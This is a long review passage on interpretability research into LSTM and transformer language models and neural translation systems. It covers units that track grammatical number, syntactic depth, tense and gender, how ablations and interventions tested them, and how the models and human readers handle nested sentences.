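The researchers measured syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. In their example, "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth climbs to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are", where the long subject ends. Depth tends to rise as a sentence goes on, so a unit that only counted words, like the length units of Shi and colleagues, would correlate with it. To prevent this, they chose their data so that depths from 3 to 8 were evenly spread over word positions 7 to 12. That left 4,033 positions from 1,303 sentences.

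A linear regression on the hidden states of all 1,300 units predicted depth with an R² of 0.85 on held-out data. A small group of units had exceptionally large weights. Because large weights can be misleading when units are correlated, the researchers also removed the whole group and compared the effect on accuracy with that of removing random groups. Accuracy dropped significantly on the natural sentences and in three of the four mismatched "near the car" conditions, which included sentences with and without an adverb. In the fourth, "the boys near the car greet", the drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

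The researchers could interpret the activity of only one unit in the group, unit 1150. Its activity rises after the subject, stays positive until the main verb and then drops sharply. This pattern held when a relative clause with its own verb came between the subject and the main verb, and in longer sentences with two extra nouns and verbs. The unit seems to track whether the main subject's verb is still to come, which is simpler than the depth the researchers were looking for. The two are related because depth usually falls at the verb.

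Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to the number units. The researchers scaled each recurrent weight into a gate by the largest activity of the unit it came from, then calculated its z-score, which is its distance from the average scaled weight in standard deviations.

| Connection from unit 1150 | To plural unit 776 | To singular unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
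| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates open and the input gates closed. If it adds 4 to the sum inside a forget gate and subtracts 4 from the sum inside an input gate, and everything else cancels out, the forget gate is at 0.98 and the input gate is at 0.02, as in the worked example. When the unit turns negative after the verb, the two values swap, and the number unit can store the number of a new subject.

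The number units also inhibit each other. The weights between them are positive, but an active number unit has a negative value, so it pushes down the other's input and forget gates. A strong plural signal therefore makes it harder for a singular signal to persist, and vice versa.

The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. The researchers removed it only along with the rest of its group, and they did not set it by hand to see whether the number units would then lose the subject's number or store another noun's number instead. The large z-scores show that the connection is exceptional, but each gate also sums hundreds of other inputs, so the scores don't show how much of the gate's change the connection causes.

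### What reappeared in other networks

A circuit in one trained network could be a chance result of its starting weights. Lakretz and colleagues state in a footnote that their key findings also held when they trained the same model from other random starting weights and with other settings, but they don't say how many networks they trained or which findings they checked.

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, re-examined the original English model with a different method. They searched for a small set of units, and values to give them, that would make the model switch to the other verb form while changing its other predictions as little as possible. Overwriting an average of 3.3 units at every word reversed the choice of verb in 99.3% of cases. The set included unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. The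 search set unit 776 to −1 for one direction of change and unit 988 to −1 for the other, which fits the negative coding.

The search also selected units 79 and 498 in every run. Neither had stood out when Lakretz and colleagues zeroed units one at a time, so the two number units are not the only way to control the verb. When De Cao and colleagues trained five new copies of the model and intervened only at the subject, they again needed few units, 4.7 on average, and succeeded in 88.7% of cases. A few units can therefore change the verb in each copy, but this doesn't show that each copy contains the same circuit.

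The most detailed replication, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), examined Gulordava's Italian model and 19 others that differed only in their starting weights. Nineteen of the 20 models had a unit that stored the subject's number without letting the next noun change it. In seven of those, a single unit coded both numbers, one as positive and the other as negative, so separate singular and plural units are only one possible solution. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing two units reduced accuracy to chance on average, and no model required removing more than three. The models also had similar units for grammatical gender.

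Removing still more units lowered accuracy on these sentences to below 50% in every model, because the models then mostly predicted the singular. This matches the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues found in English. Lakretz and colleagues lacked suitable resources to look for syntax units in Italian, but assumed that similar ones must exist because the gates behave correctly. The finding that number is stored locally is therefore well replicated, but the evidence for unit 1150 comes from the English model and a footnote.

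### Is it syntax?

Lakretz and colleagues concluded from this circuit that LSTMs are "to some extent" using "genuinely syntactic processing mechanisms". The alternative is that the network uses a rule of thumb that usually gives the right answer.

The model is not simply making the verb agree with the latest noun. That rule would fail on every mismatched sentence, and the intact model got about 90% of those with "near the car" right. Agreement with the first noun is harder to rule out. Lakretz and colleagues mention it as an earlier suggestion, and it gives the correct verb in all seven of their patterns because the subject always comes first. The model could therefore score well on these sentences using either this rule or syntax. A sentence such as "near the cars the boy greets the guy" could distinguish the two, because its first noun is not the subject.

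Unit 1150 provides better evidence. A unit that stored the first noun's number only until the next verb would fail in "the boy that watches the dogs greets the guy", because it would release the number at "watches". Unit 1150 stays positive past verbs like "watches" and drops only after the main verb. To do this, the network must distinguish a verb inside the relative clause from the verb that belongs to the subject, which requires much more than tracking the order of the nouns.

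However, the researchers plotted unit 1150 in relative clauses, where its behavior is most syntactic, but left such clauses out of their constructed agreement tests. Those tests therefore don't show whether the number units still lead to the right verb in these clauses. Removing the group of syntax units did lower accuracy on the natural sentences, some of which contain relative clauses, but that score averages over many kinds of sentence.

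Similar networks have also been found to use rules of thumb for relative clauses. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, trained LSTMs directly to predict the number of the verb. Unlike people, these networks made far more errors after a relative clause than after a phrase like "from the popular rock singers". The researchers then lengthened the clause in "the lion that the tigers ate" by adding "hungry" and "extremely hungry" before "tigers". Errors on the main verb became rarer, but the networks' predictions for the verb inside the clause increasingly agreed with "lion" instead of "tigers", as if the clause had already ended. Linzen and Leonard concluded that the networks had learned to treat relative clauses as short. Gulordava's model was trained on a different task and may not use the same rule, but the result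 shows that a network can respond to the start of a clause without tracking where it ends.

Jumelet and colleagues' results support the syntactic account for plural subjects. When they counted only the subject's contribution, accuracy on phrases like "the boys near the car" rose from 92.0% to 100%, so the model connects the verb to the right noun. When both nouns were singular, the same restriction lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 93.0%. Some correct singular verbs evidently come from the default rather than the subject, so they are not evidence of syntax. Kuncoro and colleagues report that agreement improves when syntax determines the network's architecture, so ordinary LSTMs had not learned everything about sentence structure that could help them with agreement.

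On balance, the qualified claim holds, because the model stores the subject's number separately from that of the latest noun, and at least one of its units tracks the main clause across other nouns and verbs. This is far from a full analysis of the sentence. The circuit can store number for only one distant subject at a time, but an English sentence can have two, when the clause between the first subject and its verb contains another subject separated from its own verb.

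## What the number units predicted about nested sentences

In the sentence "the sons that the girl near the fathers loves avoid the farmer", "sons" needs the verb "avoid" and "girl" needs "loves", with at least one other noun between each subject and its verb. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (*Cognition*, 2021), Lakretz and colleagues predicted that a model with so few long-range number units would get "avoid" right and "loves" wrong, because "sons" comes first and occupies those units.

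The prediction is informative because a network whose memory simply faded with distance would have more trouble with "avoid", which is further from its subject than "loves" is.

### One nested sentence, word by word

The table shows what each group of units should hold after each word. Short-range units switch to the number of the latest noun or verb.

| Word taken in | Long-range units | Short-range units | Verb form needed next |
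|---|---|---|---|
| sons | plural, from "sons" | plural, from "sons" | – |
| that | plural, from "sons" | plural, from "sons" | – |
| girl | plural, from "sons" | singular, from "girl" | – |
| near the | plural, from "sons" | singular, from "girl" | – |
| fathers | plural, from "sons" | plural, from "fathers" | singular, "loves" |
| loves | plural, from "sons" | singular, from "loves" | plural, "avoid" |

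After "fathers", both groups of units hold a plural value and neither holds the number of "girl", so the model should give "love" a higher probability than "loves". After "loves", the long-range units still hold the number of "sons", which should make "avoid" more likely than "avoids".

Without "near the fathers", the short-range units would still hold the number of "girl" when the model has to predict "loves", but the long-range units would favour the plural. The outcome would depend on which group had more influence, so Lakretz and colleagues made no firm prediction for this shorter sentence.

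### Four kinds of Italian sentence

They tested the prediction on Gulordava's Italian model, which handled nested sentences better than the English one. Its most important number unit, 815, is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Removing it lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% when a singular noun followed a plural subject, and from 98% to 95% when a plural noun followed a singular subject. Neither result is close to chance, so other units must help.

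The prediction would fail if one of those other units were free to store the inner subject's number, so Lakretz and colleagues also plotted the second and third most important units in nested sentences. The second stored the main subject's number too, less reliably than unit 815, and the third showed no clear long-range storage.

The researchers generated 4,096 sentences of each of four types. The table gives translated examples and the model's results when the two subjects differed in number.

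| Type | Example up to the last verb tested | Inner or second verb | Main verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | almost no errors | not tested |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | almost no errors | not tested |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | many errors, but better than chance | better than chance |
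| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | worse than chance | better than chance |

The successive sentences are a close control for the nested ones because, up to the second verb, they differ only by the word "says". That word completes the first subject-verb pair before the second subject appears. Unit 815 returned almost to zero at that point and then stored the second subject's number. In nested sentences, it kept the main subject's number until the main verb, even when the inner subject and verb had the opposite number.

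Lakretz and colleagues plot the error rates instead of listing them, but their statistical tests support the predicted order. A difference in number between the two subjects increased errors more on the inner verb than on the main verb, and more when the inner subject and verb were far apart (p < 0.001 for each comparison).

The below-chance score is the most informative result, because a network that had only lost the number of "girl" would still be right about half the time. Lakretz and colleagues attribute the extra errors to the main subject's number, which the long-range units were still carrying.

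Removing unit 815 while the model processes nested sentences would test that explanation directly. If the explanation is right, accuracy should fall on the main verb and rise on the inner verb, where the unit would no longer supply the wrong number. Lakretz and colleagues report ablations only for sentences with a single subject-verb pair, so the evidence linking the unit to the nested errors is its plotted activity.

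### Sixty-one Italian readers

Lakretz and colleagues then asked whether people make the same errors. They recruited 61 native Italian speakers studying psychology at the University of Milano-Bicocca. Each participant read 540 sentences over two sessions, one word every half second. A third of the sentences were acceptable, a third had a verb of the wrong number, and the rest were fillers, many with other kinds of error. Participants pressed a key when they noticed an error and judged the whole sentence at the end. The researchers counted each missed wrong verb as an agreement error.

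Participants made few errors on successive sentences, though more than the model did. In nested sentences, they missed more wrong verbs when the two subjects differed in number. As in the model, and in line with the main prediction, this effect was larger on the inner verb than on the main verb in both the short version (p = 0.02) and the long one (p = 0.008).

A second prediction was that lengthening the inner dependency would greatly increase the effect of mismatched subjects, as it had in the model. Participants made more errors in the longer sentences, but the increase in the effect of mismatched subjects was not statistically significant. People stayed above chance on the inner verb of the long nested sentences, where the model had fallen below it, though Lakretz and colleagues call this human result marginal (p = 0.028).

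The gap between below-chance and above-chance performance is also hard to interpret because the two tests differ. The model chose between two verb forms before either appeared, so guessing would give 50%. People had to notice a wrong verb after reading it, and a reader who is reluctant to report errors will miss many of them even if they know the grammar well. False alarms on acceptable sentences could help correct for this reluctance, but the researchers reported them separately because nobody can tell which of the two verbs a false alarm refers to.

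They concluded that the network does not process nested sentences recursively, that is, by applying the same procedure at each level of nesting. They left open whether people differ from it in kind or only in degree. People may be able to manage two long dependencies at once but not three, while the network can manage only one.

### Other explanations for the same errors

Most readers cannot follow sentences with two levels of nesting, such as "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away". Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020) give this example in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* and propose that such limits arise because the brain, like the network, relies on a few specialised units for each grammatical feature.

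Older theories explain the difficulty without such units. Dependency locality theory gives each verb a difficulty score based on how many new nouns and verbs lie between it and the words it connects to. In the example, the score is 3 at "bit", 7 at "chased" and 5 at "ran", so readers should struggle most at the middle verb. According to another theory, similar nouns interfere with each other when a reader retrieves a subject from memory, and according to a third, rare structures are hard because readers do not expect them.

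The experiment in Milan does not clearly favour specialised units over these theories. Lakretz and colleagues acknowledge that a memory-retrieval model also predicts more difficulty on the inner verb than on the main one. The human data did not confirm the prediction about lengthening the inner dependency, which followed more directly from the network's circuit. The network does have the advantage that its errors follow from training on ordinary text, with no assumed grammar or parsing procedure.

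Transformers can also fail on nested sentences. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested eight of them in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* The transformers were nearly perfect when the inner dependency was short, but an earlier version of the study was titled *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). A below-chance score alone therefore does not show that a model has an LSTM-style number unit, so the evidence from unit 815's activity is still essential.

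### One unit for three nouns

The prediction assumes that one unit can store only one number. *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues, 2021) reports an exception in a network trained on an artificial language. The language had five nouns, five verbs and five filler words, and the researchers could vary the depth of nesting separately from the distance between words. They trained six types of recurrent network on it, including some with an added stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first.

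All six network types handled longer distances than they had seen in training, but none reliably handled deeper nesting. In deeply nested sentences, LSTMs did well on the innermost and outermost verbs and poorly on those in between. People have a similar weakness, as they often accept a doubly nested sentence whose middle verb is missing. Dependency locality theory also predicts that difficulty peaks at the middle verb, so this weakness does not distinguish that theory from the network account.

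The researchers then removed the units of one LSTM one at a time. No single removal greatly reduced accuracy on the innermost verb, which suggests that several units carry the latest noun's number. Removing unit 23 brought accuracy on several outer verbs close to chance when their subjects were singular. The unit's activity also differed depending on whether each of three successive nouns was singular or plural. The differences were large for the latest noun and smaller for earlier ones.

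A simple rule shows how one value can hold three numbers. Let n be +1 for a singular noun and −1 for a plural one, and update the stored value C at each noun:

new C = C/3 + 0.6n

Starting from 0, the sequence singular, plural, singular gives 0.6, −0.4 and 0.467. The final value is positive, so the last noun is singular. Subtracting 0.6 and multiplying by 3 recovers −0.4, which is negative, so the second noun is plural. Adding 0.6 and multiplying by 3 then recovers 0.6, so the first noun is singular. This recovers the nouns' grammatical numbers from last to first, the order in which nested verbs need them.

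This rule only illustrates unit 23's pattern, but it shows why such a code is fragile. The first noun now shifts the stored value by only 0.067 in either direction, so a little leakage or noise can erase the difference. Unit 23 did lose the first noun's number in a test with two nouns and 12 filler words between each pair of nouns or verbs.

A small number of units therefore does not by itself limit a network to tracking one subject. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the limits of both the natural-language and artificial-language networks reflect the nesting in their training text. They still consider the comparison with people fair, because the Italian model's 80 million training words exceed their estimate of what a child hears in three years, and people rarely encounter long nested sentences either.

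### Searching for the smallest set of units

De Cao and colleagues used gradual training to find the small sets of units that reverse the English model's choice of verb. Their intervention replaces the hidden state h with

ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

Here m is a list of zeros and ones, and b is a list of replacement values. Units with m = 1 take their value from b, and the rest keep their original value. The model originally gave one verb form a higher probability than the other. The search adjusts m and b to minimise the ratio of that form's probability to the other's, and the intervention succeeds when the ratio falls below 1.

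The method also limits the number of ones in m and penalises changes to the model's predictions at other words. Since training cannot gradually adjust a value that is either 0 or 1, the search allows intermediate values and rounds them at the end.

Overwriting units at every word had recovered units 776 and 988. When the researchers overwrote units only at the subject, the search selected units 79, 93, 498 and 630 in all ten runs and never selected 776 or 988. Overwriting only at the subject still reversed the verb's number in 88.8% of cases.

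A possible reason is that these four units are in the first layer, going by their numbers, while units 776 and 988 are in the second. De Cao and colleagues suspect that the units they found at the subject start storing the grammatical number, while other units or cell states hold it afterwards. Their formula fits this explanation because it changes the hidden state and not the cell state. A single change to unit 776's output would leave its stored value in place.

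De Cao and colleagues also searched for units that switch the model between "he" and "she" in sentences about a person's occupation. Overwriting an average of 3.3 units at every word switched the pronoun every time, and no unit selected in a pronoun search was also selected in a number search. They conclude that the units for each task have no other discernible role. But their evidence comes from short template sentences, and a unit could have another role in text that the templates do not cover. They also did not test nested sentences, so their results support the importance of the number units but not the prediction about two subjects.

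### Number neurons during training

The LSTM studies examined trained models, so they didn't show how the number units formed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in transformers. At first, the models always preferred singular verbs. The largest model then learned agreement within the first 2% of training, and its accuracy stayed high while the neurons responsible for agreement continued to change.

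At each stage, the researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons at the subject that accounted for at least half of the agreement effect. In the largest model, this set shrank from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then grew to 41 at step 50,000. Most of the 21 were still in the set at the end of training.

The early preference for singular verbs resembles the singular default in the LSTMs. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, also found that changing plural features in a transformer affected the verb more than changing singular ones. Nobody has shown that LSTM number units form in the same way. Researchers could test this by saving copies of an LSTM during training and repeating the ablations on each copy.

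## Tense, number and gender neurons in translation models

The tests of the number units involved a choice between two forms of one verb. Translation allows a more demanding test, in which researchers change a neuron while the system processes an English sentence and check whether the translation changes tense, number or gender. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* and counted how often it succeeded. They also proposed a way to find promising neurons without labelled text, by assuming that a neuron matters if independently trained networks contain a similar one.

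### Eighteen encoders, one English text

Bau and colleagues trained LSTM systems to translate from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. They also trained an auto-encoder, a network that reproduces the English sentence it receives. For each of the six tasks they trained three networks, each on a different set of 500,000 sentences from United Nations documents, for a total of 18 networks. Each network had two layers of 500 units and used attention. The networks computed a vector for each word from its letters, so they could use endings such as "-ed".

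The experiments concern the top layer of the encoder. Because every encoder takes in English, Bau and colleagues could run the same test sentences through all 18 and compare neurons word by word, even when the target languages differed. They calculated the correlation between each neuron in a network and every neuron in the other networks. The score they call MaxCorr is the strongest of these correlations, ignoring the sign:

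MaxCorr(i) = max |ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ)|, over all neurons j in all other networks

Here xᵢ is the list of neuron i's values across the words of the text, and ρ is the correlation coefficient, which lies between −1 and 1. The sign of ρ doesn't matter because training can give the same kind of neuron either sign, as the reversed sentiment units showed.

Suppose there are only three networks. For each of three neurons in network 1, the table uses made-up values to give the neuron's strongest correlation with any neuron in each of the other two networks.

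| Neuron in network 1 | Best match in network 2 | Best match in network 3 | MaxCorr | MinCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

MaxCorr ranks neuron A first because network 2 contains a near copy of it with the opposite sign. MinCorr ranks each neuron by the weakest of its best matches in the other networks. It puts neuron B first because both other networks contain a fairly similar neuron.

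LinReg approximates each neuron as a weighted sum of all the neurons in another network, and ranks neurons by how small the error is. This can find information that the other network spreads over several neurons. For example, if a neuron is the sum of two independent neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each is only 0.71, but the regression reconstructs it exactly. SVCCA ranks directions instead of single neurons, by how closely they match directions in another network.

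### Fifty erased neurons

To test whether highly ranked neurons matter, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual, then set some neurons to zero at every source word before the decoder started. They measured the loss in translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches a human reference.

In an English-Spanish network, erasing the 50 neurons ranked highest by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg, a tenth of the layer, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points. Erasing the 50 ranked lowest lowered it by only 2 to 3 points. With SVCCA, removing five directions lowered it by 15 points. The other language pairs showed the same trend.

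The gap might only reflect a difference between active and idle neurons, since a neuron that hardly varies carries little information and may also correlate weakly with all the others. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, a companion study by largely the same researchers, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) checked this by ranking the neurons of a single network by variance. Fewer than 10% of the top 50 neurons were also in the top 50 of the cross-network ranking, and erasing neurons in order of variance did less damage than erasing them in cross-network order. Whether a neuron has a counterpart in other networks therefore provides information about its importance that variance alone does not.

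However, zeroing can exaggerate the effect of some neurons. Dalvi and colleagues plotted a neuron whose value is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Setting it to zero gives every word the value that normally marks the middle of a sentence, which may disrupt the decoder more than a lack of position information would. The experiment also removes neurons in groups, so it does not show how much the translations depend on any one of them.

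Training several networks to rank the neurons of one takes a lot of computation. Bau and colleagues found that using saved copies from different stages of a single training run gave similar results, with 34 of the top 50 neurons in common for an English-Spanish network and 33 for an English-Arabic one.

### Position, brackets and the gender of "islands"

Many of the highest-ranked neurons track a word's position in the sentence. In one English-Spanish network, position explains 92% of the variance of neuron 464, ranked first by MaxCorr, and 88% of the variance of neuron 342, ranked second. Neuron 260, ranked third, depends almost entirely on the word itself and responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "or".

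Neurons that track position are even more common in the MinCorr ranking, making up 13 of the top 20. This suggests that such neurons form in most of the networks. They resemble the counting units that Shi and colleagues found, although the decoder here, unlike theirs, has attention.

Bau and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to words inside parentheses, brackets or quotation marks. They fitted one bell curve to each neuron's values inside these marks and another to its values outside, then used the two curves to classify each word as inside or outside. Across the 15 translation networks, the median F1 was 0.68 for the best neuron and 0.26 for the second-best. The gap was largest in a Russian network, at 0.81 against 0.15. In 13 of the networks, the best neuron ranked in the top 38 of 500 under MaxCorr. In the other two, it scored barely higher than the second-best, so neither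 network had a clear bracket neuron.

Searching without labels can turn up neurons nobody would have thought to look for. One neuron responds strongly to a number at the start of a sentence but not to numbers elsewhere. This is useful in United Nations resolutions, whose paragraphs are numbered. Another neuron roughly detects years, but it also responds to "7439th" and "10.15", which also contain four digits.

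Neuron 269 in the English-Spanish network tracks grammatical gender, which English nouns do not have. Its value is high for "islands", "activities" and "measures", whose Spanish translations are feminine, and low for "states", "principles" and "aspects", whose translations are masculine. The encoder processes only English text, yet it has learned a distinction between nouns that is useful only for writing Spanish. Bau and colleagues identified this neuron from plots and give no score for it, but they report an F1 of 0.85 for neuron 120, which responds to plural nouns.

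### A tense neuron and its counterparts

The neuron that Bau, Belinkov and colleagues studied most closely is number 8 in an English-Arabic network. It tends to be positive for present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and "recalls" and negative for past-tense verbs such as "published" and "disbursed". Sajjad and colleagues call neurons of this kind switch neurons. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.56 for neuron 8 on tense in their 2018 preprint and 0.66 in the published paper.

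Some of the neuron's errors come from spelling. It is weakly positive for the plural nouns "videos" and "punishments", and also positive for "Spreads" when it is used as a noun. The "-s" that marks a present-tense verb after "she" or "it" also marks most plural nouns, and the neuron does not fully separate the two uses.

The neuron's activation is correctly negative for "held", which has no "-ed" ending. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron also reflects context. But "held" is common in reports of meetings, and the network could have simply learned that this word is in the past tense. Verbs such as "put" and "set", which have the same form in the past and present, would be a better test of context.

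The table shows the neuron in each of the other networks that correlates most strongly with neuron 8. Each neuron's rank is its position among the 500 neurons in its network, ordered by how well they predict tense.

| Target language | Correlation with neuron 8 | F1 for tense | Rank in its own network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (two other networks) | 0.57, 0.66 | 0.43, 0.62 | 3, 1 |
| Spanish | 0.56, −0.36, −0.22 | 0.59, 0.46, 0.26 | 1, 3, 8 |
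| French | 0.48, −0.58, −0.69 | 0.46, 0.61, 0.60 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Russian | −0.39, 0.29, −0.50 | 0.54, 0.08, 0.52 | 1, 27, 1 |
| Chinese | −0.51, −0.18, −0.30 | 0.54, 0.29, 0.28 | 1, 2, 6 |
| English (auto-encoder) | −0.03, −0.19, −0.33 | 0, 0, 0.51 | 471, 319, 1 |

In half of the 14 translation networks, the closest counterpart of neuron 8 is also the best tense neuron, which is good evidence that the neuron did not arise by chance in one training run. The Chinese counterparts are somewhat weaker on average. Bau and colleagues suggest that representing tense in the encoder is less useful when the target language doesn't mark it on the verb.

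They also conclude that tense emerges in networks that translate but not in auto-encoders that only copy. The table supports this less clearly than they suggest. The third auto-encoder's counterpart to neuron 8 is the best tense neuron in its network, with an F1 of 0.51, and it correlates with neuron 8 more strongly than four of the translation networks' counterparts do. In the other two auto-encoders, the counterparts predict tense very badly, but hundreds of other neurons there predict it better. The table gives no scores for those neurons, so either network could still contain a good tense neuron that does not resemble neuron 8.

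### Ranking neurons with labels

Dalvi and colleagues started instead with a set of labels, such as parts of speech. They trained a probe to predict the labels and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. Their translation networks had two layers, each with 500 units running forward through the sentence and 500 running backward, so the probe received 2,000 values for every word.

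They trained the probe with an elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties so that the ranking can include both standout neurons and groups of correlated ones. To rank neurons for a whole set of labels, they started with the few highest-weighted neurons for each label, then gradually raised the share of each label's weight that the selection had to cover, adding new neurons to the list at each step.

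For English parts of speech, the probe on all 2,000 neurons was 93.5% accurate. The table shows the accuracy with only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tenth of the neurons.

| Neurons kept | Other neurons set to zero, same probe | New probe trained on the kept neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

A probe retrained on only the 200 lowest-ranked neurons still scores 80.6%, so the top neurons are less essential than the column for the unchanged probe suggests. Donnelly and Roegiest found the same pattern with the sentiment unit.

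A baseline that uses no network and gives every word its most frequent tag is 91.6% accurate, which makes all these scores less impressive. A probe can therefore succeed largely by recognising words, and a neuron with a large weight may respond to particular words more than to a grammatical category.

Some categories needed far fewer neurons than others. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that together held a quarter of the probe's weight for each label. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen, while the end of a sentence took fewer than ten and the months of the year only a couple. Nine of the ten words that most strongly activated one month neuron were months, and the tenth was "presidential". One neuron can cover a category of a dozen words more easily than a category of thousands.

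The researchers also compared the two kinds of ranking by erasing neurons from the translation system itself. Erasing the neurons most important for parts of speech damaged translation less than erasing those with the closest counterparts in other networks, but more than erasing those without close counterparts. How well a neuron predicts a linguistic property is therefore related to its importance for translation, but the two are not the same, so it was unclear whether changing a tense neuron would change the tense of a translation.

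### Five steps to a different translation

Radford and colleagues had fixed their sentiment unit for an entire review and judged the results by eye. Bau and colleagues changed neurons only at selected source words and used an automatic procedure to count successes:

1. They labelled the source and target sentences with the property of interest, such as masculine or feminine, using standard language-processing software.
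2. They used a separate alignment program to match each English word to its translation.
3. For every neuron in the encoder, they measured how well its value at an English word predicted the property of the aligned target word.
4. At each word with the original property, they set the best neuron or neurons from step 3 to a new value and let the system translate.
5. They labelled and aligned the new translation. The change succeeded if the word now aligned with a target word that had the desired property.

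Step 3 uses the property of the translation, not of the English word. This is necessary for gender, which English nouns lack, but it also means the chosen tense neuron may not be the one that best predicts English tense.

The new value comes from a formula:

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

The paper defines μ₁ as the neuron's mean value for the original property and μ₂ as its mean for the desired one, and β controls the size of the change. With a positive β, the printed formula moves the neuron's value away from the desired mean. Suppose a neuron averages −0.3 for past verbs and 0.2 for present verbs. To change past to present with β = 2, the formula gives −0.3 + 2 × (−0.5) = −1.3, which is a stronger signal for the past.

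The formula works if μ₁ is instead the mean of the desired property, giving 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.2, well beyond the typical present-tense value. The printed version also works with a negative β, giving 1.2 when β = −3. This slip probably did not affect the reported success rates, because Bau and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best results.

### How often the tense changed

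They measured how well changing neurons worked on English-Spanish translation. For tense, changing only the most predictive neuron worked best. The table shows what each selected verb aligned with after the change.

| Original tense | Other tense | Same tense | Both tenses | No past or present form | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past (1,225 cases) | 820 | 85 | 9 | 311 | 67% |
| Present (3,235 cases) | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 49% |

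The original tense survived in only 7% of the past cases and 8% of the present ones. The two directions differ mainly in how often the translation had no clear tense, which happened in 25% of the past cases and 42% of the present ones. When the translation had exactly one of the two tenses, it was the desired one 91% of the time for past verbs and 86% for present verbs. The neuron evidently has a strong influence on tense, but changing its activation often removes the tense instead of switching it.

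Bau and colleagues call the vanished cases a partial success, but some of them may have nothing to do with the intervention. A Spanish translation can turn an English verb into a noun or an infinitive, and the alignment program can miss the verb. The researchers do not give the same counts for untouched translations, which would show how often this happens without the intervention. They also do not report what happens when a randomly chosen neuron is set to an equally extreme value. This might well disrupt a translation, though it is hard to see how it could turn 820 past-tense verbs into present-tense ones.

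At the best setting for changing past to present, BLEU fell by about 2 points. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect change to the present would match the past-tense reference translation less closely. The small loss suggests that the rest of the translation mostly stayed intact.

In one example, the system translated "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" into the five target languages, and the researchers changed the tense neuron's activation only at "supported". Setting it to −20 changed the French verb from "a appuyé" to "appuie". The Russian verb changed at −1. In Arabic, a value of 10 changed the verb and also turned "the efforts of the authorities" into "the efforts that the authorities invest".

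In Spanish, the unmodified system wrote "apoyó", the simple past. Setting the neuron to −3 produced "apoyaba", the imperfect (also a past tense), and setting it to 0 produced the present "apoya". Bau and colleagues describe this as a transition from past to imperfect to present, but the neuron's values do not follow that order. An LSTM's hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, so the original value must be above −3, which puts the imperfect at the low end of the scale rather than in the middle.

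Chinese was the hardest case and needed a value of −50. The translation then included "zhengzai", which marks an action in progress, so the verb meant "is supporting". On a conference poster, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) suggest that Chinese is hard to control because it usually leaves tense unmarked. The result is impressive because the system expressed the present naturally in a language without tense endings. But −50 is 50 times the largest magnitude the neuron can reach on its own, so the example is weak evidence of how the network uses the neuron in ordinary translation. The Russian and Spanish changes to the present are more convincing because −1 is at the edge of the neuron's normal range and 0 is within it.

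### Number and the narrow range of useful values

Number was harder to control than tense. The success rate reached 37% with the five most predictive neurons, and adding more did not help. The table shows how the translation of "The interested parties" changed as the researchers varied a single number neuron at "parties".

| Value of the neuron | Spanish translation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | abiertas particulares | plural |
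| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | plural |
| −0.25 to 0 | Las partes interesadas | plural |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | singular |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | singular |
| 0.5 and 1 | Gran útil | singular |

The correct singular, "La parte interesada", appears at only one tested value. At 0.25 the noun has already changed to a word for "question", and at 0.5 the phrase is still singular but means roughly "great useful". The neuron seems to affect word choice as well as number.

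When the noun becomes singular, the article and the adjective do too. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which has learned that these words agree. That explains the adjective, which comes after the noun, but the decoder produced the singular article "La" before the noun. The changed value at "parties" must therefore have already influenced the article.

The 37% success rate can't be compared directly with De Cao and colleagues' near-perfect success at reversing the number of a verb in a language model, because the tasks are too different. De Cao's search only had to change which of two verb forms was more likely, while the translation system had to write a whole sentence in which the aligned word had the desired number. The lower rate therefore does not establish that number is more distributed in translation systems than in language models.

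### What a 21% success rate means for gender bias

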